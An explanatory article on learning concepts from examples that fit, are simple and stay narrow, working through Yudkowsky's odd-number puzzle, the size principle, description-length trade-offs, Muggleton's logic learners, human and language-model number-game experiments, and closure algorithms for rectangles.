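# Learning explanations that fit the facts, are simple, and do not generalise too far

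## Explanations that fit, are simple, and stay close to the examples

Concept learning is the task of working out from examples which cases belong to a category. A child does this when learning what "dog" means, and a machine-learning program does it with labelled photographs. The learner sees few examples compared with the cases that may turn up later, so it has to generalise, and many explanations will fit everything it has seen. The usual advice is to choose the simplest, but the simplest explanation often covers far more than the examples support, so some researchers have asked for explanations that are simple and also stay close to the evidence. Statisticians, linguists, philosophers of science and AI safety researchers have all run into this problem, mostly under different names.

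A small puzzle about numbers contains most of the difficulty. It comes from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of explanations. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers questions about seven of them. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the category, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. Yudkowsky listed four rules that agree with all seven answers. They part ways on numbers that nobody has asked about yet:

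| Rule | How many numbers it includes | 6 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no | no |

A rule here is a candidate explanation that sorts cases into those that belong and those that do not. It fits if it agrees with every observed example, or with nearly every one if the data contain errors. A rule's extension is the set of all cases it includes, observed or not. A rule is narrow if its extension is small compared with those of the other rules that fit. A rule is simpler the shorter its description is in a stated language, or the lower it scores on a stated measure of complexity.

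Simplicity alone picks out the rule "all odd numbers". This rule fits the examples only because the three excluded numbers happen to be even and nobody asked about a negative or very large odd number. It includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which Yudkowsky gives as examples of numbers that have little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd.

Narrowness alone picks out the bare list. No fitting rule can include less, and a learner who adopts it has learned nothing, since it turns away 7 and every other new number. Yudkowsky's complaint about the list is that it is not simple. With four numbers this looks like a weak complaint, because "3, 5, 13, 19" takes fewer characters to write than "odd numbers from 3 to 19". The complaint gets stronger as examples accumulate. After a thousand positive examples the list has a thousand entries, while the description of the odd numbers is as short as ever. (Which rule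 wins at four examples depends on how one scores length.)

Yudkowsky was looking for rules like the two in the middle of the table. In the page's terms, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 are simple and conservative, and the primes from 3 to 19 are slightly more complicated and more conservative. The page does not state a preference between them.

A rule can also cover few cases without staying close to the examples. The rule "3, 5, 13, 19 and 9⁹⁹⁹" fits and, with five members, is narrower than either of the middle rules, but 9⁹⁹⁹ is very far from anything observed. The rule is ruled out because it is arbitrary, so simplicity excludes a rule that narrowness cannot. Conservative generalisation, which extends a concept beyond its examples but only to cases much like them, seems to need both simplicity and narrowness.

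Narrowness also differs from avoiding mistakes. A reader of the Arbital page asked whether a conservative concept was just a simple classifier that avoids false positives (cases it wrongly includes). Yudkowsky resisted this summary because every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid them. In the example of the seven numbers, none of the four rules wrongly includes 4, 14 or 28, so a heavier penalty for false positives on the examples leaves the rules tied. A learner can measure the size of a rule's extension without knowing any of the right answers, so narrowness is a separate requirement.

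### Why the examples never settle the rule

These four rules are only a few of those that fit. Suppose the category can be any set of whole numbers from 1 to 30. Seven of these numbers have labels and 23 do not, so 2²³ = 8,388,608 rules agree with the data. Exactly half of those rules include 21, and the same is true for every other number without a label.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by the same kind of counting. If there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible answers to each, and the learner has seen *m* of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain consistent with the data. At any unseen input, equally many of these functions give each of the *k* answers. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally probable therefore assigns probability 1/*k* to every answer at every unseen input,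 however much data it has seen.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell applied this point to machine learning in his 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell imagined a learner that keeps every rule consistent with its examples and classifies a new case only when all of those rules agree. If the learner's language can describe every possible set of cases, the rules agree only about the cases it has already seen, so it cannot classify any others. For any new case, each remaining rule that includes it is matched by another that differs only in excluding it, so a vote among the rules would always be tied.

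Mitchell used the term "bias", with no pejorative sense, for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this inductive bias, restriction and preference. A learner that can express only ranges of odd numbers has a restriction bias and will never arrive at the primes. One that can express all four of Yudkowsky's rules and chooses the shortest has a preference bias.

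Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner cannot get the bias from experience alone, because learning which kinds of rule tend to work is itself a learning problem, and the counting argument applies to it too. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born computing some fixed function, and each day a test kills those that get the answer wrong. The creatures alive after three days have all answered three tests correctly. But if the original population was a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day, because selection can pass on an existing bias but cannot create one.

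Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations, is one such bias. Its justification is weaker than its reputation suggests, partly because the length of an explanation depends on the language used to express it. For someone who never deals with numbers outside the range 3 to 19, "odd" already means "odd and from 3 to 19", and the unlimited rule needs extra words. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more generally that an encoding that makes one hypothesis short can be exchanged for another that makes it long, and that no fact independent of the encoding determines which hypothesis is simple.

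Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which people's preference for the simpler rule is very strong but hard to defend. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, using arithmetic that wraps round at 19. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Almost anyone would guess that it returns its input unchanged, and so gives 0 for 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also matches the three observations, and it gives 9 for 0. The size of the family each function comes from does not settle the choice. The cubic belongs to a large family that could fit anything, but it also belongs to the family of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which has 361 members, the same number as the family of straight lines, ax + b. This smaller cubic family feels rigged to suit the data and the straight lines do not, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue that, apart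 from that feeling, the two cases are formally symmetric.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the classical theorems concern the whole class of rules a learner is choosing from. If the class is limited enough in its capacity to fit arbitrary data, a rule's error rate on the examples is probably close to its error rate on new cases. This holds even for a small class made up entirely of complicated rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the maxim "choose the shorter of two rules that fit". The classical guarantee also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples. If the person with the category in mind only ever asks about numbers below 30, the guarantee does not cover 9⁹⁹⁹.

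This need not lead to scepticism about learning. An earlier paper, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022), argues that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that someone has chosen. We can reasonably ask only that such an algorithm do as well as possible relative to that model. Whoever chose the model is then responsible for the bias.

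Narrowness is also a bias, and the seven answers support it no more than they support simplicity, so any argument for it has to rest on something else. Yudkowsky argued for it from the teacher's position. The examples may be ambiguous in ways the teacher has not noticed, and then the learner does not have the information to work out what the teacher meant by looking for the simplest rule. Its safest course is to stick to things very similar to the positive examples. This argument depends on how much harm a wrongly included case would do. Where wrongly excluding a case would do more harm, the same reasoning favours a broader rule.

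### Where the three-part goal comes from

The idea took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, and appeared in several places in 2016, including Yudkowsky's Arbital page. In the Arbital discussion that March, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested an alternative in *To me, the most natural way* (Christiano, 2016), which was to keep a probability distribution over what the concept might mean and then produce whatever is most likely to count as an instance. Yudkowsky doubted that this was equivalent to drawing one simple, narrow boundary, because a mixture of simple rules might still give its highest score to something bizarre.

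In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford, which MIRI later published as *AI Alignment*. Near the end, he asks for a way of classifying burritos that covers as little area as possible around the positive examples but still leaves room for a new burrito. MIRI's research agenda from the same year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), took up the problem under the heading "conservative concepts". Taylor and colleagues described the concepts they wanted as "neither maximally small nor maximally simple". They acknowledged that this describes a gap between two failures more than a target, and said it was not yet clear whether such concepts form a natural kind.

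Two years later, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, stated the goal concisely. *Open-Category Classification* (Turner, 2018) opens with the burrito passage from the Stanford talk. Turner then asks for learning algorithms whose explanations "fit the facts seen to date, are simple, and don't generalize too far afield". Turner called this an example of conservatism and proposed to achieve it by penalizing a classifier for the amount of space its categories take up.

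### Answering "no" and answering "unknown"

People use "conservative" for both Yudkowsky's puzzle and Turner's version, but the two differ in how they treat inputs outside the boundary. In the puzzle, every number gets a yes or a no, and a conservative rule gives few yeses. Turner wanted a classifier that can reliably output "I don't know" when an input is far from anything in its training data.

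Suppose the person's category is all the odd numbers, and the next question is whether 21 belongs to it. A learner that has settled on the odd numbers from 3 to 19 wrongly answers "no". A learner that abstains answers "unknown", which cannot be wrong but gives no help. Abstaining is better if there is a person to ask, because "unknown" gives the learner a reason to ask them and "no" does not. If nobody is available and the learner will leave 21 alone either way, the two answers have the same practical effect.

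Computer scientists have treated abstention as a separate kind of answer with its own drawbacks. A learner that always answers "unknown" never errs, but it is as useless as the bare list. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework of the same name, in which the learner may decline to answer but its definite answers must be correct. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) placed that framework at one end of a scale and, at the other, an older model in which the learner must always give a definite answer and its mistakes are counted. The paper studied the cases in between, where a learner can decline less often if it is allowed some errors.

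Getting a learner to abstain in the right places is harder than giving it the option. The 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown* reviews two old methods: rejecting inputs the learner is uncertain about, and adding a "garbage" class for everything irrelevant. It finds neither sufficient, because a learner may be certain about an unfamiliar input. For example, a learner that has adopted the rule "all odd numbers" would accept 9⁹⁹⁹ with no uncertainty.

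The two senses of "conservative" are related. Taylor and colleagues suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases, which excludes anything doubtful. Which cases are unambiguous depends on which rules are still candidates. If the bare list is one of them, only 3, 5, 13 and 19 satisfy every rule, and the learner is in the same position as Mitchell's. If the list is dropped and the other three rules are kept, 7, 11 and 17 are included as well.

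Any case of learning from examples therefore raises four questions: which rules fit, which of those is the simplest and in what language, which is the narrowest, and which one the learner chose. For the seven numbers, over eight million rules fit even within the range 1 to 30. "All odd numbers" is the simplest of Yudkowsky's four in ordinary English, and the narrowest possible rule is the list of seven numbers itself. The fourth question has no answer yet because the puzzle doesn't include a learner.

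## Four rules for the same numbers: when simplicity favours the narrower rule

The rule that a preference for simplicity selects from the four depends on where the examples came from. Suppose for now that nobody asked any questions. A computer program uses one of the rules, restricted to the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and prints random numbers that fit it. Each number that fits is equally likely every time, and repeats are possible. The program prints 3, 5, 13 and 19, and a learner has to work out which rule it is using.

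The four rules cover 50, 9, 7 and 4 of the numbers up to 100. If the program is using "all odd numbers", the chance that it prints these four in this order is (1/50)⁴, or one in 6,250,000. Under "odd numbers from 3 to 19", the chance is (1/9)⁴, or one in 6,561, so the output is about 950 times as probable under the narrower rule. Of the 50 odd numbers up to 100, 41 lie outside the range 3 to 19, and four random draws from all 50 would be unlikely to miss every one of them.

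If a rule h covers |h| cases, the probability of drawing n given examples from it is (1/|h|)ⁿ if it includes them all, and zero otherwise. Among rules that fit the examples, smaller ones are therefore more likely than larger ones, by a factor that grows exponentially with n. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called this the size principle in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*.

On its own, the size principle favours the bare list. Murphy (2007), in *Bayesian concept learning*, gives a subtler example of this problem. Someone sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 and guesses "powers of two". Leaving out 1, six numbers below 100 fit this rule, so the examples are almost 5,000 times as probable under it as under "even numbers". But they are about twice as probable again under "powers of two except 32", which nobody would guess. Murphy argues that a learner also needs a prior, a judgement of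 how plausible each rule was before seeing any examples, and that the prior should count against unnatural exceptions. A preference for short descriptions is one such prior.

### Adding the description to the data

Simplicity and narrowness can be compared if both are measured in bits. *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (Wallace and Georgeff, 1983) defined an explanation as a message in two parts. The first part states a theory, and the second encodes the data using the code that would be shortest on average if the theory were true. The best theory gives the shortest message overall.

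For the printed numbers, the first part is a description of the rule, with a length of L(h) bits. The second part has to say which member of the extension came up each time. Picking out one of |h| equally likely members takes log₂|h| bits, so the total is

L(h) + n · log₂|h|.

This is the size principle measured in bits instead of probabilities. If a rule h has prior probability 2^(−L(h)), the rule with the shortest message is also the most probable rule given the examples.

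The description lengths depend on the language, so suppose they are 5 bits for "all odd numbers", 12 for "odd numbers from 3 to 19", 14 for the primes in that range and 26 for the list. The table gives the total bits as the examples accumulate, assuming that the program prints only 3, 5, 13 and 19.

| Rule | Description | Extension | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples | 6 examples | 15 examples |
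|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 5 | 50 | 16.3 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 38.9 | 89.7 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 12 | 9 | 18.3 | 21.5 | 24.7 | 31.0 | 59.5 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 14 | 7 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 56.1 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 26 | 4 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

After four examples, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" gives the shortest total message, and the primes give one half a bit longer. "All odd numbers" takes seven fewer bits to state, but each example takes about two and a half more bits under it, so its advantage is gone by the third example. The bare list does badly because the message has to list the numbers in the rule and then say which of them came up each time.

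Wallace and Georgeff added the condition that a message counts as an explanation only if it is shorter than the plain data. Writing out four numbers between 1 and 100 without a theory takes 4 × log₂100, or 26.6 bits. "All odd numbers" (27.6 bits) and the list (34 bits) fail this test, and the two middle rules pass.

The same thing happened in one of Wallace and Georgeff's examples, where the task was to infer a simple machine from a string of letters it might have produced. A machine with one state allows the letters in any order, and a machine with seven states followed the string most closely. Neither gave an explanation shorter than the 66 bits needed to write the string out, and the best explanation used four states.

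The leading rule changes as examples arrive. "All odd numbers" leads after one or two, the range from 3 to 19 leads from the third to the fifth, the primes lead from the sixth, and the list leads from the fifteenth. The later changes occur only because the program keeps printing the same four numbers. If it were using the odd numbers from 3 to 19, a 9 or a 15 would soon appear and rule out both the primes and the list. After fifteen numbers, all from these four, the list is a plausible guess, because if the rule were the primes, the chance of all fifteen draws landing on them would be about one in 4,400.

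The stipulated 12 bits is too low for the range rule. There are 1,275 possible ranges of consecutive odd numbers below 100, so naming one takes about 10.3 bits, plus 5 for "odd", or 15.3 in total. With that length, "all odd numbers" still wins after four examples, by 27.6 bits to 28.0, but loses after five. Changing the language adds or removes a fixed number of bits, while the bits needed for a rule with a large extension grow with every example, so the arbitrariness of simplicity does the most damage when there are few examples.

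A learner can keep all four rules and weight each by its probability. The chance that a new number belongs is then the total weight of the rules that include it. With the original lengths and four examples, the range from 3 to 19 gets 55% of the weight, the primes 38%, "all odd numbers" 7% and the list about 0.1%. This makes 7 almost certain to belong, and gives 9 a 62% chance and 21 a 7% chance.

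### When the rule has only to explain the labels

Suppose instead that someone else picks the numbers, for reasons unconnected with the rule, and the program only answers yes or no. Given the number 13, every rule that fits the examples predicts "yes" with certainty. The label therefore takes no bits to encode, so the second part of the message disappears and the totals are just the description lengths: 5, 12, 14 and 26 bits. "All odd numbers" has the lowest total after four examples and would still have it after a million, as long as none of them contradicted it. The weighted average over the rules gives 21 a 99% chance of belonging.

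Tenenbaum called this older approach "weak Bayes" because it gives every rule that fits the examples the same likelihood of 1. He wrote that it is the right model when the learner or a random process chooses the objects and a teacher labels them, but not when a teacher deliberately provides examples of the concept, as a parent does by pointing at dogs. Either approach can handle counterexamples by giving any rule that includes one a likelihood of zero.

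Murphy shows what goes wrong if a learner ignores the fact that its examples were sampled from the rule. Suppose the candidate rules for 16, 8, 2 and 64 are "powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers below 100", all equally plausible at the start. If the learner assigns the examples a likelihood of 1 under each rule, it gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging, however many powers of two it sees.

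Occam's razor favours narrow rules only if a rule has to explain why these particular examples appeared. If a rule has to explain only the examples' labels, it favours the shortest rule, however broad that rule is.

The size principle does not apply to Yudkowsky's puzzle because, in Arbital's telling, the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. The highest number it asked about was 28, and the highest odd one was 19. The lack of a positive example above 19 results from those choices and is not evidence about the category. The 24.7 bits that made "odd numbers from 3 to 19" the winner apply only to the program that prints numbers, so the puzzle needs another reason to prefer a narrow rule.

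The learner can get one by weighing how bad its mistakes would be on numbers it hasn't seen. Suppose wrongly including a number is c times as bad as wrongly excluding one. The learner should then include a number only if the odds that it belongs are better than c to 1. With the weights from the description lengths alone, the odds are about 102 to 1 for 21, 516 to 1 for 9, and two million to 1 for 7. If c is 200, the learner includes exactly the odd numbers from 3 to 19. If c is 1,000, it also drops 9 and 15, leaving the primes.

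This produces the same boundaries as the size principle, but for a different reason. Unlike with the size principle, further positive examples between 3 and 19 do not tighten the boundary unless they eliminate a rule, because otherwise they leave the odds for 21 unchanged. The result also depends on somebody setting c correctly. A commenter on the Arbital page proposed counting false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives, which is slightly too low to exclude 21 in this example.

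### Muggleton's version for logic programs

The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton ran into the same problem in the 1990s while building programs that learn logical rules, such as "an animal is a mammal if it has milk". An earlier program, Cigol, looked for the shortest theory. Muggleton explains in *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (1995) that Cigol could not learn from positive examples alone, because the simplest rule is the one that includes everything, and that rule fits any set of positive examples.

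His first remedy was a formula that multiplied a reward for brevity by (1 − g)ᵐ, where m is the number of examples and g is the rule's generality, the probability that a randomly chosen case satisfies the rule. Muggleton proved that, with enough examples, the right rule would score higher than any given wrong one. But the formula penalises generality only mildly. For the four rules above, the range from 3 to 19 would need nine examples to score higher than "all odd numbers", compared with three under the size principle.

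A year later, in *Learning from Positive Data*, Muggleton derived the trade-off from an assumption about sampling. He started from E. M. Gold's theorem on the limits of learning a grammar from correct sentences alone. Muggleton observed that two candidates always fit any set of sentences: the language of all possible sentences, which is very general and easy to describe, and the language of only the observed sentences, which is very specific and hard to describe. He wanted neither, so he looked for a compromise between size of description and generality. MIRI sought a similar compromise in its agenda twenty years later.

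In Muggleton's setting a teacher picks a target rule at random, with simpler rules more probable, and then picks m examples at random from the cases that satisfy it. The logarithm of the probability that a fitting rule H is the target comes out as

m · ln(1/g(H)) − sz(H) + a constant,

where sz(H) is the size of the rule's description. A rule loses points for being long and for being general, and the penalty for generality grows with m. For the numbers from 1 to 100, g is |h|/100 and the formula ranks the rules exactly as the code lengths do. Using a probability in place of a count lets the formula handle infinite extensions, including the unrestricted odd numbers.

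Muggleton also proved that after m positive examples, such a learner's expected error is at most (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m. For a similar learner that sees both positive and negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. These bounds are 11.5% and 10.7% for 100 examples, and 1.6% and 1.5% for 1,000 examples, so judging by the bounds, a learner loses very little by seeing only positive examples.

The proof assumes that the learner knows how probable each rule was to begin with and how often each kind of case occurs, that no rule covers more than half of all cases, and that the prior probabilities fall off in a particular way. Muggleton found the first assumption "more worrying" than the second, since a real learner has no access to the teacher's probabilities. The bound also weights each mistake by how often the case comes up, so a rule could be wrong about every very large number and still have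 a tiny expected error if such numbers hardly ever occur.

In a small test of the theory, Muggleton's program Progol4.2 learned a classification of animals, the illegal positions in a chess endgame and a toy English grammar, from training sets of 5 to as many as 1,280 examples. It measured a rule's generality by generating random cases and counting how many the rule covered, which requires no labels. At every point, its accuracy was above the level the theory guaranteed. When all the examples were positive, it needed fewer of them for the animals and the grammar but more for the chess positions.

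### What people do with the same numbers

Tenenbaum tested the size principle on people, using healthy ranges of insulin and cholesterol and a "number game" much like the printing program above. Participants see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that an unknown program has produced, and they say which others it is likely to produce. Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published the largest collection of answers in 2016. It covers 255 sets of one to four numbers, with judgements from 606 people about every number from 1 to 100. Later researchers have used it to test both language models and theories of human learning.

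*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compared the majority answers in this collection with a list of 33 arithmetical rules. The more numbers people had seen, the more often their answers matched the narrowest rule that fit, though the effect was weaker than in a Bayesian model with the size principle built in.

The gap can be large for particular sets. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) assigns a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and 0.05 to "even numbers". Lake and his co-authors trained a neural network to imitate that model, then tuned it on people's answers. For 66 and 78, the tuned network gave "even numbers" a weight of 0.46. On sets it had not been trained on, its predictions correlated at 0.81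 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

Lake and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian model fitted poorly because it started with the wrong idea of which rules people find plausible. Fitting a separate prior to each of its 5,084 rules changed the correlation only slightly, to 0.67. Letting the likelihoods vary freely as well raised it to 0.78. This suggests that the misfit comes mainly from the likelihood, which includes the size principle, although a model with half a million free parameters could also be capturing other patterns. A learner who was not quite sure that the numbers were a random sample would also generalise more widely than the size principle implies, but the study did not test that explanation.

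The order of the examples also affects which rule people choose, but it can't affect the formula's result, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same product. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, modelled an earlier experiment on this order effect. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first settled on "numbers around 30" and kept to that rule even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. People who saw the same seven numbers with 31 near the end settled on "multiples of three" and ignored the 31. The researchers' model, which keeps only a limited pool of candidate rules and revises them as each number arrives, reproduced both results.

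### What language models do

Language models have also been tested on the game, with mixed results. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini all 255 sets, asked it about every number from 1 to 100 for each set, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then compared its answers with several versions of Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. The figures below measure the distance between each version's predictions and o1-mini's answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum).

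| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, with arithmetical rules and intervals given equal weight | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, with that weight and the noise level tuned | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle: all fitting rules get the same likelihood | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the single most probable rule, with no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
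| No prior: the smallest fitting rule wins | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version without a prior matches o1-mini best and people worst. For that version, the smallest rule that fits a single number is the number itself, and o1-mini behaved roughly this way. When shown only 15, it adopted the bare list, accepting 15 and little else. It began to generalise when it had more examples. In 2007, Murphy described this pattern as a peculiarity of learners without a prior, which start narrow and broaden as data come in, while a Bayesian learner starts broad and narrows.

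The model fits people's answers slightly better without the size principle (0.33) than with it (0.36), which is consistent with the finding that people generalise more widely than the principle predicts. This is weak evidence against the principle, because the tuned model includes it and fits better than either version. Bazigaran and Sohn did not tune the version without the principle.

Other models of that period made different mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the given numbers, while Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly everything. Padmanabhan's team, which tested Llama-3-8B and four others, also found that it said "yes" far too often, to 85% of the questions compared with 24% for people. Without help, none of the five showed a strong preference for narrower rules as examples accumulated. After 93, 43, 83 and 53, people favour "numbers ending in 3", which has 10 members,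 over "odd numbers", which has 50. GPT-4o did so only when the prompt first listed the properties of each number, and its answers then came very close to people's.

GPT-4o could state these properties almost perfectly when asked, so it apparently lacked the habit of generating the candidate rules. The size principle is a way to weigh candidate rules against each other, but not a way to generate them. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general objection to Bayesian accounts, in which researchers usually write the list of rules by hand. The paper studied small models that had seen four members of a familiar category, such as birds or sports. It found evidence that the models average the examples and then amplify whichever features tend to matter, without running through a list of rules. It did not test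 a narrow category against a broad one that also fitted the examples.

All the models in the 2025 comparisons are now old. The newest test of the number game is in *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 258 psychology experiments run on 50 language models, the latest from April 2026. One example closely resembles Yudkowsky's puzzle. The program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether it is likely to produce 41. Only 18% of the 11 people asked said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, explaining that 41 is odd, like all the numbers so far.

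Wu and colleagues picked this case because models and people disagree sharply on it, so it does not show how common such disagreements are. The models' answer is also defensible. With the description lengths used earlier, "all odd numbers" takes 21.9 bits after three examples and "odd numbers from 15 to 39" takes 23.1, which would make 41 more likely than not to belong. A model that was only 70% sure could give the same answer ten times in a row. But another example, if it were an odd number between 15 and 39, would make the narrower rule's description the shorter of the two.

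## Healthy ranges of insulin and cholesterol: choosing the smallest rule that covers the examples

In the number game, people generalised more widely than the size principle predicts, but the principle predicted people's answers better in Tenenbaum's other task. In this task, a person counts as healthy if their insulin and cholesterol levels each lie between some minimum and maximum. On a chart with insulin along one axis and cholesterol along the other, the healthy levels form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Tenenbaum showed people a few dots on a blank screen, told them the dots were random examples of healthy levels, and asked them to draw the rectangle. Nobody saw an example of an unhealthy level.

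Six people each drew 216 rectangles. The number of dots ranged from 2 to 50, and the dots spanned from a quarter of a unit to 8 units in each direction, in a window 24 units wide. Tenenbaum measured how far beyond the outermost dots people placed the rectangles' edges and compared this gap with the predictions of three learners.

The simplest learner draws the smallest rectangle that covers the dots. The other two are Bayesian: they average over all possible rectangles and draw a boundary around every point with a better than even chance of being healthy. The "sampling-blind" Bayesian is Tenenbaum's "weak Bayes", which ignores how the dots were chosen. If it expects rectangles to be about σ units across, a point at distance d beyond the dots has a chance of e^(−d/σ) of being healthy, whatever the dots look like. For a "size-principle" Bayesian with no prior view about size, the chance works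 out as

1/(1 + d/r)ⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of dots and r is the distance they span in that direction. The chance falls off faster when the dots are more numerous or closer together.

The table gives the gap, in screen units, that each learner would leave on each side if both Bayesian learners expect rectangles about 5 units across. Tenenbaum found that, with this value, the size-principle learner fitted people's answers very well.

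| Learner | 2 dots spanning 1 unit | 2 dots spanning 8 | 6 dots spanning 1 | 6 dots spanning 8 | 50 dots spanning 1 | 50 dots spanning 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rectangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling-blind Bayesian | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Size-principle Bayesian | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

People left a wider gap when the dots were further apart and a narrower gap when there were more dots. The distance between the dots also mattered less when there were many. Only the size-principle Bayesian shows this pattern. Changing σ would raise or lower all the values in the sampling-blind learner's row, but the gap still would not depend on the dots.

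Six people is a small sample, and Tenenbaum reported only their average. The participants knew that the dots were a random sample, so the experiment is good evidence that people use this information when they have it. It is weaker evidence of what people do when they have to guess where the examples came from.

With only a few dots, then, people do not draw the smallest rectangle. But unlike both Bayesian answers, the smallest rectangle never includes an unhealthy level, as long as the healthy levels form a rectangle.

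### The cases that every fitting rule includes

Suppose four healthy people have these levels of insulin and cholesterol, in suitable units: (6, 170), (9, 160), (11, 185) and (8, 195). Any rectangle that covers all four must extend at least from 6 to 11 for insulin and from 160 to 195 for cholesterol. It must therefore include (11, 195), although none of the four people had levels close to that. Only some of the rectangles that fit include (12, 180).

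The version space is the set of candidate rules that fit the examples. The closure of the examples is the set of cases that every rule in the version space includes. The closure algorithm outputs this set, which for rectangles is the smallest rectangle that covers the examples. If the candidates were all possible sets of levels, the closure would contain only the four people's levels, and the learner, like Mitchell's, could not generalise beyond them. Restricting the candidates to rectangles adds all the other levels in the closure.

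The closure algorithm cannot produce a false positive if the true rule is one of the candidates. The true rule fits the examples, so it belongs to the version space. The closure contains only cases that every rule in the version space includes, so the true rule includes them all. This argument does not require the examples to be numerous, random or typical.

Choosing the smallest rectangle is reliable only if the true rule is one of the candidates. If high insulin were healthy only in people with low cholesterol, (11, 195) might well be unhealthy, but the rectangle would still include it. The examples also have to be correct. If an unhealthy person with an insulin level of 40 is recorded as healthy, the rectangle stretches to 40, and adding more healthy examples will never shrink it.

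The smallest rectangle avoids false positives but produces false negatives. Suppose the healthy range is really 5 to 15 for insulin and 150 to 200 for cholesterol. The rectangle around the four examples covers only 35% of that area, which is typical for so few examples, and wrongly excludes the rest. If healthy people are spread evenly over the true rectangle, the smallest rectangle around n people covers an average of ((n − 1)/(n + 1))² of the true area. On average, it misses 64% of healthy levels after 4 examples, 33% after 10, 8% after 50 and 0.4% after 1,000.

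Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proved a guarantee that holds however people are spread. With probability at least 1 − δ, the closure algorithm's error after m examples is at most

(21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m.

Here d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the candidates, the largest number of points that they can divide into positives and negatives in every possible way. For rectangles it is 4, so with 95% confidence the error is at most 15% after 1,000 examples and 1.5% after 10,000.

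The guarantee applies when the candidates are "intersection-closed", meaning that the overlap of any two candidates is also a candidate, as with rectangles. Hanneke's proof uses the fact that the closure algorithm errs only by leaving out healthy levels, and that this error can only shrink, because each new example either leaves the rectangle unchanged or enlarges it within the true one. For any learner, the error on some distribution falls no faster than the guaranteed rate, apart from a constant factor. So for rectangles, never including an unhealthy level adds little error in the long run. Unhealthy examples would not help the algorithm, because the closure of the healthy ones already excludes them.

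### Learning without false positives

The idea of a learner that may miss cases but may never wrongly include one dates back to the start of modern learning theory. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, *A Theory of the Learnable*, the learner sees only positive examples, may ask whether any case of its choice belongs, and must produce a rule with no false positives. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that this model differs from PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), which is usually credited to Valiant's paper. In PAC learning, the learner sees both positive and negative examples and may make both kinds of error.

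In 1987 Balaubramaniam Natarajan studied the same problem without the questions. Natarajan required the learner to output one of the candidate rules and showed that this is possible provided that the candidates have a finite VC dimension and the closure of every sample is itself a candidate. Haim Schweitzer's *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples* (1990) studied learners that may output a rule from outside the candidates, as did Jyrki Kivinen later.

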